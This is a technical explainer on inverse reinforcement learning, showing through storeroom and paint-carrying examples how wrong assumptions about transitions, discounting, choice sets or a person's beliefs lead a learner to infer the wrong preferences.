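# Inferring preferences from observed behaviour with incomplete knowledge of the environment

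## Preference inference and what the learner is assumed to know

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from its behaviour. It matters for machines that work beside people, since few people could write down everything they care about in a job, let alone quantify it. The standard mathematical treatment, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), requires the machine to know a good deal before it starts observing.

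A robot joins a person who restocks shelves in a storeroom. It doesn't know whether the person cares only about speed or also about staying clear of the forklifts. Two aisles lead to the far shelves. The shorter one runs past the forklift bay, and the person carries a box down the longer one. The robot may conclude that the person wants to avoid forklifts, but whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the robot already knows about the storeroom, the job and the person. In this example, the robot is the learner and the person is the observed agent, whom much of the literature calls the expert, even when that agent is a beginner.

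### Running planning backwards

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the Markov decision process (MDP) as by far the most popular model of an observed agent. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The reward function represents the agent's preferences, and the other components describe the circumstances in which the agent pursues them.

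The value of an action includes its later consequences. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the discounted reward that the agent can expect in total if it takes $a$ in $s$ and chooses as well as possible from then on. This quantity satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of walking down an aisle includes the walk itself and whatever the person can do at the other end, weighted by the chance of getting there.

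If the learner assumed that people always take the action with the highest value, one careless step could rule out the true reward function for good. Many methods therefore assume a softmax policy (some papers say "Boltzmann-rational"), where a policy is a rule for choosing actions:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}$$

The agent is more likely to choose better actions, but it is never certain to do so. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours them. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it comes close to taking the best action every time.

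*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains two ways to read this formula. Bayesian work in machine learning treats the randomness as the agent's error. Economists who study sequences of choices instead assume that the agent always picks the best option, and that its choices look random only because they depend partly on things the learner cannot see. If those hidden influences follow a certain distribution, the choices look to the learner exactly like a softmax, though with values from a slightly modified Bellman equation.

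Planning computes behaviour from a complete MDP, including its reward function. IRL infers the reward function from behaviour and the rest of the MDP. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the learner receives a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and an MDP without its reward function, and looks for the reward function that best explains the trajectories.

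Inferring preferences can work better than copying actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. If it only copies a demonstrator's turns, it can fail at a junction the demonstrator never visited, whereas a robot that has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a new route. Copying can also fail in a team. The storeroom robot has a different body and a different share of the work from the person, so the person's actions may be wrong for it even when both serve the same goal.

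### Scoring a candidate reward function

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), turned the backward step into an application of Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability $P(R)$ for each candidate reward function, watches a set $D$ of state-action pairs, and computes

$$P(R\mid D) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^*_R(s,a'))}$$

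where $Q^*_R$ is the value that each action would have if $R$ were the true reward function. The learner supposes that the person has this reward function, plans on the person's behalf, looks up how likely each observed action would then have been, and multiplies.

The storeroom robot starts with two candidates with equal priors. Under the first, the person cares only about speed, and the short aisle has a value of −10 against −12 for the long one. Under the second, the person also dislikes forklifts, which lowers the short aisle's value to −15. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a detour down the long aisle is 0.12 under the speed-only candidate and 0.95 under the forklift candidate. After seeing one detour, the robot raises its probability for the forklift candidate from 50% to 89%, and after a second, to 98%. If the robot had assumed that the person chooses much less reliably, with $\beta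 = 0.1$, the first detour would have raised that probability only to 56%.

Those values come out of planning, and planning needs the transition model. This is easy to miss. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the full probability of the data contains the transition probabilities of the observed steps, and that these cancel when the learner compares reward functions. They do cancel, but $T$ is still there inside $Q^*_R$. The method of Bajgar and colleagues makes the dependence plain, because it estimates the values first and then recovers the reward by rearranging the Bellman equation:

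$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

A learner with the wrong $T$ subtracts the wrong amount. Bayesian IRL can, however, treat $T$ as uncertain. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds the transition probabilities fixed in its main argument, but an appendix extends the inference to them.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, goes about it differently. It takes the reward to be a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where a feature is some measurable aspect of a state or action, such as the distance to the nearest forklift. The learner totals the features along the observed trajectories. It then looks for the probability distribution over trajectories that has the same average totals and is otherwise as random as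 possible, so that it commits to nothing the data do not demand. Gammelli and colleagues write the result for a world with chance in it as

$$p(\tau\mid w) = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\!\big(w^\top f(\tau)\big)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the feature total of trajectory $\tau$ and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The transition model appears explicitly in that product, and the fitting procedure uses it again. In each round the learner computes the behaviour that its current weights imply, calculates the feature totals this behaviour would produce, and shifts the weights by the gap between observed and predicted totals. Rawat and Rust point out that the classic algorithm requires knowledge of $T$ and a set of states small enough to enumerate. It can do well when the environment is well documented, and few environments are better documented than a road network.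 Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back for testing.

### What the standard problem takes as given

According to Bajgar and colleagues, the learner in IRL knows every element of the MDP except the reward and, possibly, the transition function. The learner is thus assumed to know the states, actions, discount factor, features and set of possible tasks, and possibly the transition model, and to see all of the agent's behaviour. The standard problem also assumes that the agent follows a fixed, near-optimal policy and that its beliefs match reality. In a team, each of these assumptions is doubtful. Even when they all hold, they do not settle identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer.

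The first assumption is that the learner knows the possible states and actions. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), the robot plans with a task-level description of the shared environment, which tells it what actions each party can take and where they may lead. A designer can supply this description for a simple task, but a person in a real storeroom can also phone the supplier, borrow a trolley from next door or decide that the shelf is full enough. If the description lacks these actions, the robot will mistake them for noise or for unusual instances of the actions it includes.

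Arora and Doshi call it "often unrealistic" to expect full knowledge of the transition model. Teams add another difficulty because the learner is part of the observed agent's environment. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) describes a robot that opens doors in a maze for a person who cannot open them. What happens when the person walks towards a door depends on the robot, so the person's transition model must include the robot's own behaviour. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct while their behaviour stays fixed, but fails when everyone is learning at once. It therefore usually fails for new teammates, who tend to be learning at the same time.

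The discount factor gets less attention. Rawat and Rust observe that researchers often treat it as known, though some estimate it. Two people at the same bench may plan quite different distances ahead. Someone whose shift ends in ten minutes has little reason to tidy up for the afternoon, and a learner that assumes a longer horizon could wrongly infer that they don't mind mess.

The features and tasks the learner considers limit what it can conclude. Designers usually pick the features by hand, and Arora and Doshi stress how sensitive the accuracy of IRL is to this choice. If the person takes the long aisle to greet a colleague, and no feature records the colleague, the learner will attribute the choice to the forklifts or to something else it measures. A robot that considers only "restocking" and "cleaning" cannot infer that someone is "taking inventory". People also switch tasks midway.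 Arora and Doshi describe drivers whose style changes before, during and after another car merges into their lane, so the learner must work out which reward function applies to each stretch of driving, perhaps without knowing how many reward functions there are. In ad hoc teamwork, where teammates cooperate without earlier joint training or agreed conventions, a newcomer may not know what the possible tasks are.

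Another assumption concerns how well the learner can observe behaviour. In the formal definition in Arora and Doshi's survey, the learner observes every trajectory perfectly. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans* gets sensor readings of the person that may be noisy or partial, and it cannot rely on having a complete history of the person's actions when part of the scene is hidden. Cameras also miss some aspects of actions. In Arora and Doshi's example, a fruit picker grips ripe and unripe fruit with different force, and a robot working alongside cannot see the difference.

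In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption of a fixed, near-optimal agent because people are often still learning while the data are collected. Their example is a film viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. They note that earlier work allowed for imperfect people but assumed that the imperfect policy stayed the same over time. The softmax alone does not model this learning, because it scatters choices around the correct values, whereas a beginner acts on incorrect values that change over time. An experienced worker can also become a beginner when a robot arrives, because the worker then has to find out what the robot will do.

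The last assumption, which economists call rational expectations, is that the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption, and it is especially strong for people who divide up work and so see different things. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a robot estimates what its human teammate believes about a changing household that the person sees only in part. The robot would not need this estimate if people's beliefs always matched reality, because it could use its own map instead.

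### Whose ignorance it is

Some of these failures involve gaps in the learner's knowledge, and others involve gaps in the observed agent's. Both kinds can produce the same behaviour and the same mistaken inference, but they need different remedies.

Suppose that a barrier closes the short aisle, and that the person knows this but the robot does not. The robot's map shows the aisle as open, so when the robot sees the person take the detour, it still assigns 89% probability to the forklift candidate. If the map had included the barrier, the detour would have been almost certain under both candidates, and the robot would have learned almost nothing from it. The error comes from the robot's own incomplete knowledge, and a better map would correct it.

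Now suppose that the night shift removed the barrier. The robot watched them do it, but the person has not heard. In the morning the person takes the long aisle again, for the same reason as the day before, and the robot again infers a dislike of forklifts, even though its map is now accurate. A robot that had missed the change and still had the barrier on its map would have made a better inference. The robot needs to know what the person believes about the storeroom, not more about the storeroom itself. In terms of the formula, it should compute $Q^*_R$ with the subjective dynamics, the transition model that the person believes in.

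Arora and Doshi make the same distinction for perception. In some of the methods they survey, the learner observes the agent's states and actions imperfectly, while the agent is fully aware of them. In others, the agent senses its own state imperfectly and acts on a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

### Incomplete and imperfect information

Game theorists divide the cases differently, into imperfect and incomplete information. A player has imperfect information when it knows the rules and every player's goals but cannot see the full current state. Kuhn poker, one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, is about the smallest case. Two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and the third card stays hidden. Both players know the deck, the permitted bets and the payoffs. The only thing a player holding the queen doesn't know is whether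 the opponent has the jack or the king.

Incomplete information is ignorance about the game itself: who the other players are, what they want and what they know. A card player who cannot tell whether the opponent is trying to win or letting a child win has this problem even with all the cards face up. The storeroom robot has both problems, because it cannot see the forklift behind the shelves and does not know what the person wants. IRL is designed to deal with incomplete information, but its standard form assumes that the reward function is the only part of the game the learner does not know.

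John Harsanyi showed in 1967 how to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. Each player gets a "type", a private fact that fixes its preferences and what it knows. Chance draws the types from a prior that all players share, and each player sees only its own. Ignorance of the game then becomes ignorance of a hidden variable, which ordinary methods can handle. Bayesian IRL does something similar when it puts a prior on the reward function, and a designer can do it for the barrier by adding a variable to the robot's model for whether the aisle is open or closed. The robot can then weigh two explanations, a closed aisle and a dislike of forklifts. Without such a variable, the robot cannot infer that the aisle might be closed, however long it watches. The conversion therefore works only for unknowns that somebody has listed in advance. Harsanyi's version also needs a prior that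 all parties share, which a robot and a person who have just met may well not have.

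## How an incomplete model of the environment produces wrong preferences

A learner may be unable to infer an unknown from behaviour even if its model includes that unknown. A person's choices depend on how much they mind an outcome and how likely they think it is, and behaviour often reflects only the product of the two. A learner that is wrong about how likely the person thinks the outcome is can explain everything it observes and still infer the wrong preferences.

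### Two routes and a load that may spill

A teammate carries open tubs of paint to a workshop by one of two routes. The short route saves time, which the teammate values at 1, but it crosses a ridged floor where the paint may spill. A spill would cost the teammate $w$ on the same scale, and the teammate believes that it happens with probability $q$. The short route is therefore worth $1-qw$ more than the long one. If the teammate follows a softmax policy with $\beta=1$, that difference equals the log-odds of taking the short route:

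$$\log\frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} = 1 - qw$$

Over many trips the teammate takes the long route 88% of the time. The logarithm of 12/88 is about −2, so $qw = 3$. Further trips let the learner measure this product more precisely, but they will never split it into a probability and a cost. (The occasional short trips do help. If the teammate never took the short route, a learner that assumed perfect choices would know only that $qw$ is at least 1.)

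To infer the penalty for a spill, the learner has to assume a value for $q$. The penalty must be 30 if $q=0.1$ and 6 if $q=0.5$. A learner whose model leaves out spills in effect assumes $q=0$. The short route is then better by 1, and the learner can explain the detours only by inferring a nonexistent dislike of the ridged floor worth 3.

All these explanations fit the trips equally well. They lead to different predictions when the team moves to another site, where the short route again saves time worth 1 but has a smooth floor and a steep ramp. Everyone there agrees that paint spills on the ramp with probability 0.2.

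| Spill probability assumed at the old site | Inferred preference | Predicted use of the long route at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A spill costs 30 | 99% |
| 0.5 | A spill costs 6 | 55% |
| 0 | The ridged floor costs 3 | 27% |

The learner whose model left out spills had no reason to assign them a penalty, and the dislike it wrongly inferred doesn't apply to the new floor. It therefore expects the teammate to hurry down the ramp with open paint about 75% of the time. If the teammate's actual penalty for a spill is 30, the true figure is below 1%.

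The $q$ in the formula is the teammate's belief, so a learner can infer the wrong cost even if it measures the true spill rate carefully. Suppose paint spills on half of all trips over the ridged floor, but the teammate thinks it spills on one in ten. A learner that uses the true rate will infer a cost of 6 when the teammate's cost is 30. A user study found that mistaken beliefs can also reverse an inferred preference.

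### Counting what behaviour can reveal

The two-route problem contains a single choice. A richer environment supplies more behaviour, but the number of unknowns grows faster, so the preferences remain undetermined.

In each state, a policy assigns probabilities to $|A|$ actions that must add up to one, so the whole policy contains $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers. The reward function has $|S||A|$. The transition model has $|S||A|(|S|-1)$, because it needs a probability distribution over next states for every state and action. With the discount factor, the total is

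$$|S||A| + |S||A|(|S|-1) + 1 = 1 + |S|^2|A|$$

A seven-by-seven grid with four actions has 9,605 unknowns, but even unlimited observation of the agent's choices provides only 147 numbers. Rawat and Rust base their argument on the same comparison. Their printed total is slightly larger, but the conclusion is the same.

Of the 9,605 unknowns, 9,408 are transition probabilities. This helps explain the appeal of rational expectations, because a learner that assumes people's beliefs are correct can estimate all of these probabilities from what happens in the environment. Even if the discount factor is also known, 196 reward values remain to be determined from only 147 observed numbers, a shortfall of one for each of the 49 states.

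### The rewards that explain the same behaviour

Those 49 missing numbers have a definite form. Under a softmax policy, the relative probability of two actions in a state depends only on the difference between their values:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = \beta\,\big[Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a')\big]$$

Subtracting the same number $h(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$ therefore leaves behaviour unchanged. To find the reward function that would produce these altered values, put them into the rearranged Bellman equation:

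$$R_h(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - h(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a') - h(s')\Big]$$

$$= R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $h$ can assign any number to each state. Rawat and Rust credit this family to Ng and colleagues (1999), who called it potential-based reward shaping. The agent receives the discounted value of $h(s')$ when it moves into state $s'$ and loses $h(s')$ when it acts there. The two amounts cancel after discounting, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

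In the paint example, suppose the learner knows the teammate's spill probability of 0.1, and suppose the true penalty for a spill is 30. The trip is short, so we can ignore discounting. Let $h$ be −30 in the state where paint is on the floor and zero everywhere else. The reward for taking the short route then falls from 1 to $1 + 0.1\times(-30) = -2$, while the penalty for a spill disappears. These new rewards describe a teammate who dislikes the short route and is indifferent to spills. The invented dislike of the floor therefore reappears, even though this learner has the right spill probability.

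If $h$ is −60, the short route is worth −5 in itself and a spill earns a bonus of 30. The total is still $-5 + 0.1\times 30 = -2$, so a teammate who enjoys spilling paint but can't stand the floor would also take the long route 88% of the time.

Now suppose someone waxes the floor, and everyone knows that the spill probability has risen to 0.2. The real teammate values the short route at $1-0.2\times 30=-5$ and takes the long one 99% of the time. The teammate who is indifferent to spills still takes the long route 88% of the time. The one who enjoys spills values the short route at $-5+0.2\times 30=1$ and now takes the long one 27% of the time.

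The same thing happens in general. With new transitions $T'$, the inferred reward can be rewritten as

$$R_h(s,a) = \Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T'(s'\mid s,a)h(s')-h(s)\Big] + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)-T'(s'\mid s,a)\big]h(s')$$

The bracketed part is a harmless reshaping of the true reward in the new environment. The last term is an extra reward that varies from action to action. Because $h$ can be arbitrarily large, this extra reward can be too, no matter how little the transitions change.

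Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a matching conclusion for the standard models of behaviour. The ambiguity in the inferred reward does no harm while the learner stays in the environment where it inferred that reward, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one. That may be enough for a learner that only has to imitate. It is less reassuring in a team, because a robot that starts to help changes the environment in which it learned.

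Economists often supply the 49 missing numbers by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. To show how little a perfect fit proves, they set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. This trivial estimate also fits perfectly, and it implies that people like doing whatever they tend to do. In the economists' version of the softmax, the estimate belongs to the same family of rewards, with the agent's own value function as $h$.

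Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward in the family, and observing the agent in environments with sufficiently different transitions can shrink the family.

### When more data make the error worse

When the behaviour is ambiguous, a careful learner stays undecided, and more data of the same kind will not help. A misspecified model, which does not match the process that produced the behaviour, can make the learner certain of something false.

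Suppose the lids for the paint tubs are kept in a cupboard near the mixing room. The teammate likes using lids, but the cupboard is locked, so the teammate carries the tubs open. The robot believes the cupboard is unlocked. It considers two hypotheses, initially equally likely: the teammate values a lid at +2, or at −2. Under the softmax with $\beta=1$, the probability of carrying an open tub on a given day is 0.12 if the value is +2 and 0.88 if it is −2. Each open tub therefore multiplies the odds that the teammate dislikes lids by about 7.4. After five days, the robot wrongly puts those odds at roughly 22,000 to one.

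The robot would have done better to allow for the possibility that the cupboard was locked. Suppose it gives this a prior probability of just 1%. After five days, it still puts 98% on a dislike of lids. But a teammate who could get to the lids would use one occasionally even if they disliked them, so as the weeks pass without a single lid, a locked cupboard becomes the better explanation. After fifty days, the probability of a dislike is down to 54%. The robot is rightly uncertain again, because a teammate who can't get to the lids won't use them whether they like them or not.

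The robot was mistaken about the choice set, the options from which the teammate was choosing. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied mistakes of this type in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, and Skalse and Abate summarise them as finding that such mistakes can be catastrophic in some cases. In other cases, the effect is small. For example, if the robot had wrongly believed that the teammate could carry the paint over the roof, which the teammate would hardly ever have chosen to do anyway, its inference would barely have changed.

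### Small errors in the transitions or the discount factor

Nobody's model of a storeroom is exact, and Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct model of the environment does not guarantee nearly correct preferences.

Skalse and Abate assume that the learner sees the agent's complete policy, so its errors don't come from a shortage of data. The learner is wrong about how the agent turns its true reward function into behaviour, and it chooses a reward function that would have produced the observed policy if its assumption were correct. Skalse and Abate measure the error using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the two functions rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 means roughly that the functions are unrelated,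 as are almost any two picked at random.

Their theorems cover optimal agents, softmax agents and maximum causal entropy agents, which are closely related to softmax agents. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the agent's, the error has no guaranteed bound below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens. The same is true if their transition models differ, even for a single state and action.

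Skalse and Abate explain the mechanism for the discount factor with three states. An agent can go straight from the start to the goal, or go through a midpoint. If the reward for reaching the midpoint rises by $\gamma_1 x$ and the reward for leaving it falls by $x$, the value of the detour doesn't change for an agent with discount factor $\gamma_1$, because the discounted loss exactly cancels the gain. For an agent with discount factor $\gamma_2$, the value changes by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)x$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.95$, $\gamma_2 = 0.94$ and $x = 500$, the change is 5, which would outweigh most of the numbers in the paint example.

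One example for transitions is a grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent never hits a wall. On a slippery version of the grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. If a straight step to the right earns 3 and the diagonal steps earn nothing, going right earns 1 on average. The average is also 1 if the straight step earns −3 and each diagonal step earns 3. If each leftward step earns the negative of the matching rightward step, the agent will behave identically under both reward functions. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left. A learner that watches an agent on the slippery grid but assumes the grid is dry can therefore infer the opposite of what the agent would want on a dry grid.

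Errors of this sort must be common. Skalse and Abate point to the wide range of published estimates of how steeply people discount the future, and to a large behavioural literature finding that people don't discount at a constant rate. Sampling error is also a problem. Even a tiny error in the learner's estimate of the policy breaks the guarantee for the softmax and for every other model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward. Two agents with very weak but opposite preferences both behave almost at random, so a small error can make one look like the other. Setting a minimum size for the reward function doesn't rule out weak preferences, since one can add a large component that doesn't affect behaviour.

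These are worst-case results, so one awkward pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the inferred reward might still be close to the truth for most reward functions. A learner with a sensible prior would give little weight to a preference as odd as going diagonally but never straight. Restricting the candidate reward functions can also restore some guarantees, provided that the true one is still among them. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in practice, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. A better model therefore helps, but the theorems show that a nearly correct model is not a sufficient safeguard on its own, so the learner needs another, such as its prior.

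A softmax learner that does not fix the scale of the rewards can be wrong by any amount about the rationality coefficient $\beta$ and still recover the right ranking of policies, because doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward. In the paint example, the learner did fix the scale, by setting the value of the time saved to 1. If it had assumed $\beta=2$, it would have concluded that $qw=2$ instead of 3 and underestimated the penalty for a spill by a third.

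### Separating preferences from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a learner cannot infer an agent's beliefs and shortcomings along with its preferences from behaviour alone, even if the learner knows the environment perfectly and can predict everything the agent will do.

They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes everything that affects how the person acts on their preferences, such as biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. In the two-route example, $w$ is part of the reward function and the teammate's belief $q$ is part of the planner. The learner sees only the resulting policy.

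Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. A learner that assumes nothing about the planner therefore cannot limit its losses much. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Whatever the learner does, some reward function that it cannot rule out would make its shortfall at least half of the worst possible. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, though it does help with the ambiguity that comes from reshaping rewards.

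Scientists meet this kind of problem all the time, and they usually deal with it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't rescue the learner here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they point to three pairs that are hardly longer than a program for the policy itself:

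- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that charges 1 for whatever the person does.

None of these is useful for learning what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account is longer than these because it would have to specify every human bias and its strength. They add that any realistic account has a counterpart in which the person's preferences and the way they act on them are both reversed. For example, a teammate who hates spills and is fairly good at avoiding them behaves identically to one who loves spills and is hopeless at causing them, and the programs that describe the two are about the same length.

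Critics have replied that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept, because one can "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law stating that exactly this history occurs. The critics also point out that a realistic account of a person may be very long without being longer than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. Perhaps the shortest way to generate human behaviour is to simulate someone who has those preferences and those biases. In that case the realistic pair would be as simple as any, since the degenerate pairs would need the same program.

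Defenders answer that a realistic pair also determines which of the person's choices count as mistakes, and that nobody has found a short way to extract this extra information from behaviour. The critics seem right that this is not a proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves present the step as a conjecture.

The reversed twin is harder to dismiss. The critics note that any theory has a twin with a pair of cancelling negations in it, and that a search for simple theories would find the original first. It probably would, but only by a small margin. If the two negations add three bits to the program, a prior that halves with each bit favours the original by a factor of eight, and observing more behaviour won't increase that factor. This wouldn't matter in physics, because both versions make the same predictions. But a robot meant to help has to act on the reward function alone, and if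 the sign is wrong, it will work against the person's preferences.

Another reply is that the learner can also use what people say. Someone who says "I ought to be exercising" while watching television offers evidence about which of their actions are mistakes. But the learner can use the remark only if it assumes that such statements are usually sincere and roughly accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and they think people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want. Some of these assumptions seem easy to accept. Assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the hypothesis that the teammate wants spills but always fails to cause them, though it isn't enough to determine whether $q$ is 0.1 or 0.5.

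### Predicting an agent whose world model is unknown

Suppose an observer knows an agent's preferences but not its model of the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far the observer can then predict what the agent will do in new conditions. They have AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to any agent that chooses the action with the best expected outcome according to some causal model. They assume that the observer sees the agent's decisions and how well they turn out. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

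In one example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients who may or may not have a certain blood pressure status. Two patients in five have the status naturally. Treatment A succeeds for one of those two, and treatment B succeeds for both. Another drug then gives every patient the status. Which treatment will the agent choose?

The agent's past behaviour does not settle the question. The other three in five patients have never had the status, so the agent may believe anything about how they would respond. It might expect treatment A to succeed for between 20% and 80% of all patients, and treatment B for between 40% and 100%. It could therefore expect B's success rate to be anything from 40 percentage points lower than A's to 80 points higher. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both match every observation, but a different treatment is better under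 each.

Their first theorem states when the observer can rule something out. Take the simplest version, with an outcome $Y$ that is either success (1) or failure (0) and no other information about the patient. The observer can be sure that the agent will not choose $d^*$ after an intervention that sets a variable to $z$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y{=}1, z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(Y{=}1, z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

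where $P_d$ is the probability observed under decision $d$. On the left is the success rate of $d$ if it fails for everyone who did not already have $z$. On the right is the success rate of $d^*$ if it works for all of them. When $z$ was already common, few people fall into the unknown group and the condition is easier to meet. If four patients in five had the status naturally, and the treatments succeeded for 70% and 30% of all patients within that group, the comparison would be 0.7 against 0.5, and the observer could rule out the weaker treatment.

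Bellot and colleagues show that watching the agent in several environments where it is grounded tightens these limits. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, the limits disappear and the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the past data look like.

They also relax the assumption that the agent is perfectly grounded. If its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the lowest possible advantage of treatment B falls from −0.4 to −0.55. Relaxing the assumption that the observer knows the agent's preferences is more serious. The agent may care about its own notion of health, which the observer cannot see. If this agrees with the recorded outcome in at least 90% of successes, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the recorded outcome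 relates to what the agent wants, the limit drops to −1, the lowest value possible, and past behaviour gives no information about the choice of treatment.

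## Inferring preferences when the transition probabilities are unknown

Someone who has carried paint across the ridged floor for years knows how often it spills, but a robot that has just joined the team doesn't. This case is fairly easy because the person's beliefs are correct and only the robot has to learn the transition probabilities. The robot can estimate the transitions first and the preferences afterwards, try to manage without a transition model, or estimate transitions and preferences together.

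### Counting first, inferring second

The simplest remedy is to record how often each action led to each next state, treat the frequencies as the transition model, and run IRL as if they were exact. Economists have a refined version called two-step estimation, which Hotz and Miller introduced in 1993. As Rawat and Rust explain, inference normally requires solving the MDP repeatedly for different candidate rewards, and one sweep of planning takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations. Part of the two-step estimator's appeal is that it is faster because it avoids this repeated planning.

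In the first step, the learner estimates the transition model $\hat T(s'\mid s,a)$ and the choice probabilities $\hat\pi(a\mid s)$ from frequencies. The second step uses the economists' version of the softmax, in which the value of a state is $V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. With $\beta=1$, this gives $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and therefore

$$R(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$$

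Only $V$ is still missing. To find it, the learner sets the reward of one action $a_0$ to zero in every state, the convention that Rawat and Rust warn about. For that action the equation becomes

$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_0)V(s')$$

This is one linear equation per state. The learner solves them for $V$ and reads off all the other rewards.

The same equations show how a mistake in the first step reaches the answer. If $V$ is right but the transitions of action $a$ are wrong, the inferred reward is off by

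$$\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)=-\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\hat T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')$$

An error of 0.01 in the probability of an outcome with a penalty of 100 shifts the reward by about 1. Errors about $a_0$ can have a larger effect because they enter $V$ itself and add up over future steps, which can multiply them by about 100 when $\gamma=0.99$.

In the paint example, the teammate takes the short route on 12% of trips, so the robot observes about six crossings of the ridged floor in 50 trips. The true spill probability is 0.1 and the true penalty is 30. There is a 53% chance that the robot sees no spill in six crossings. If so, it estimates $q=0$ and can explain the detours only by assuming that the teammate dislikes the floor. If it sees one spill, it estimates $q=1/6$ and infers a penalty of 18, and with two spills it infers 9. The robot needs 900 crossings, or about 7,500 trips, to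 reduce the standard error of $q$ to 0.01.

A common fix is to start every count at one. With six crossings and no spills, the robot then estimates $q=1/8$ and infers a penalty of 24. That penalty comes almost entirely from the invented counts, though it looks plausible.

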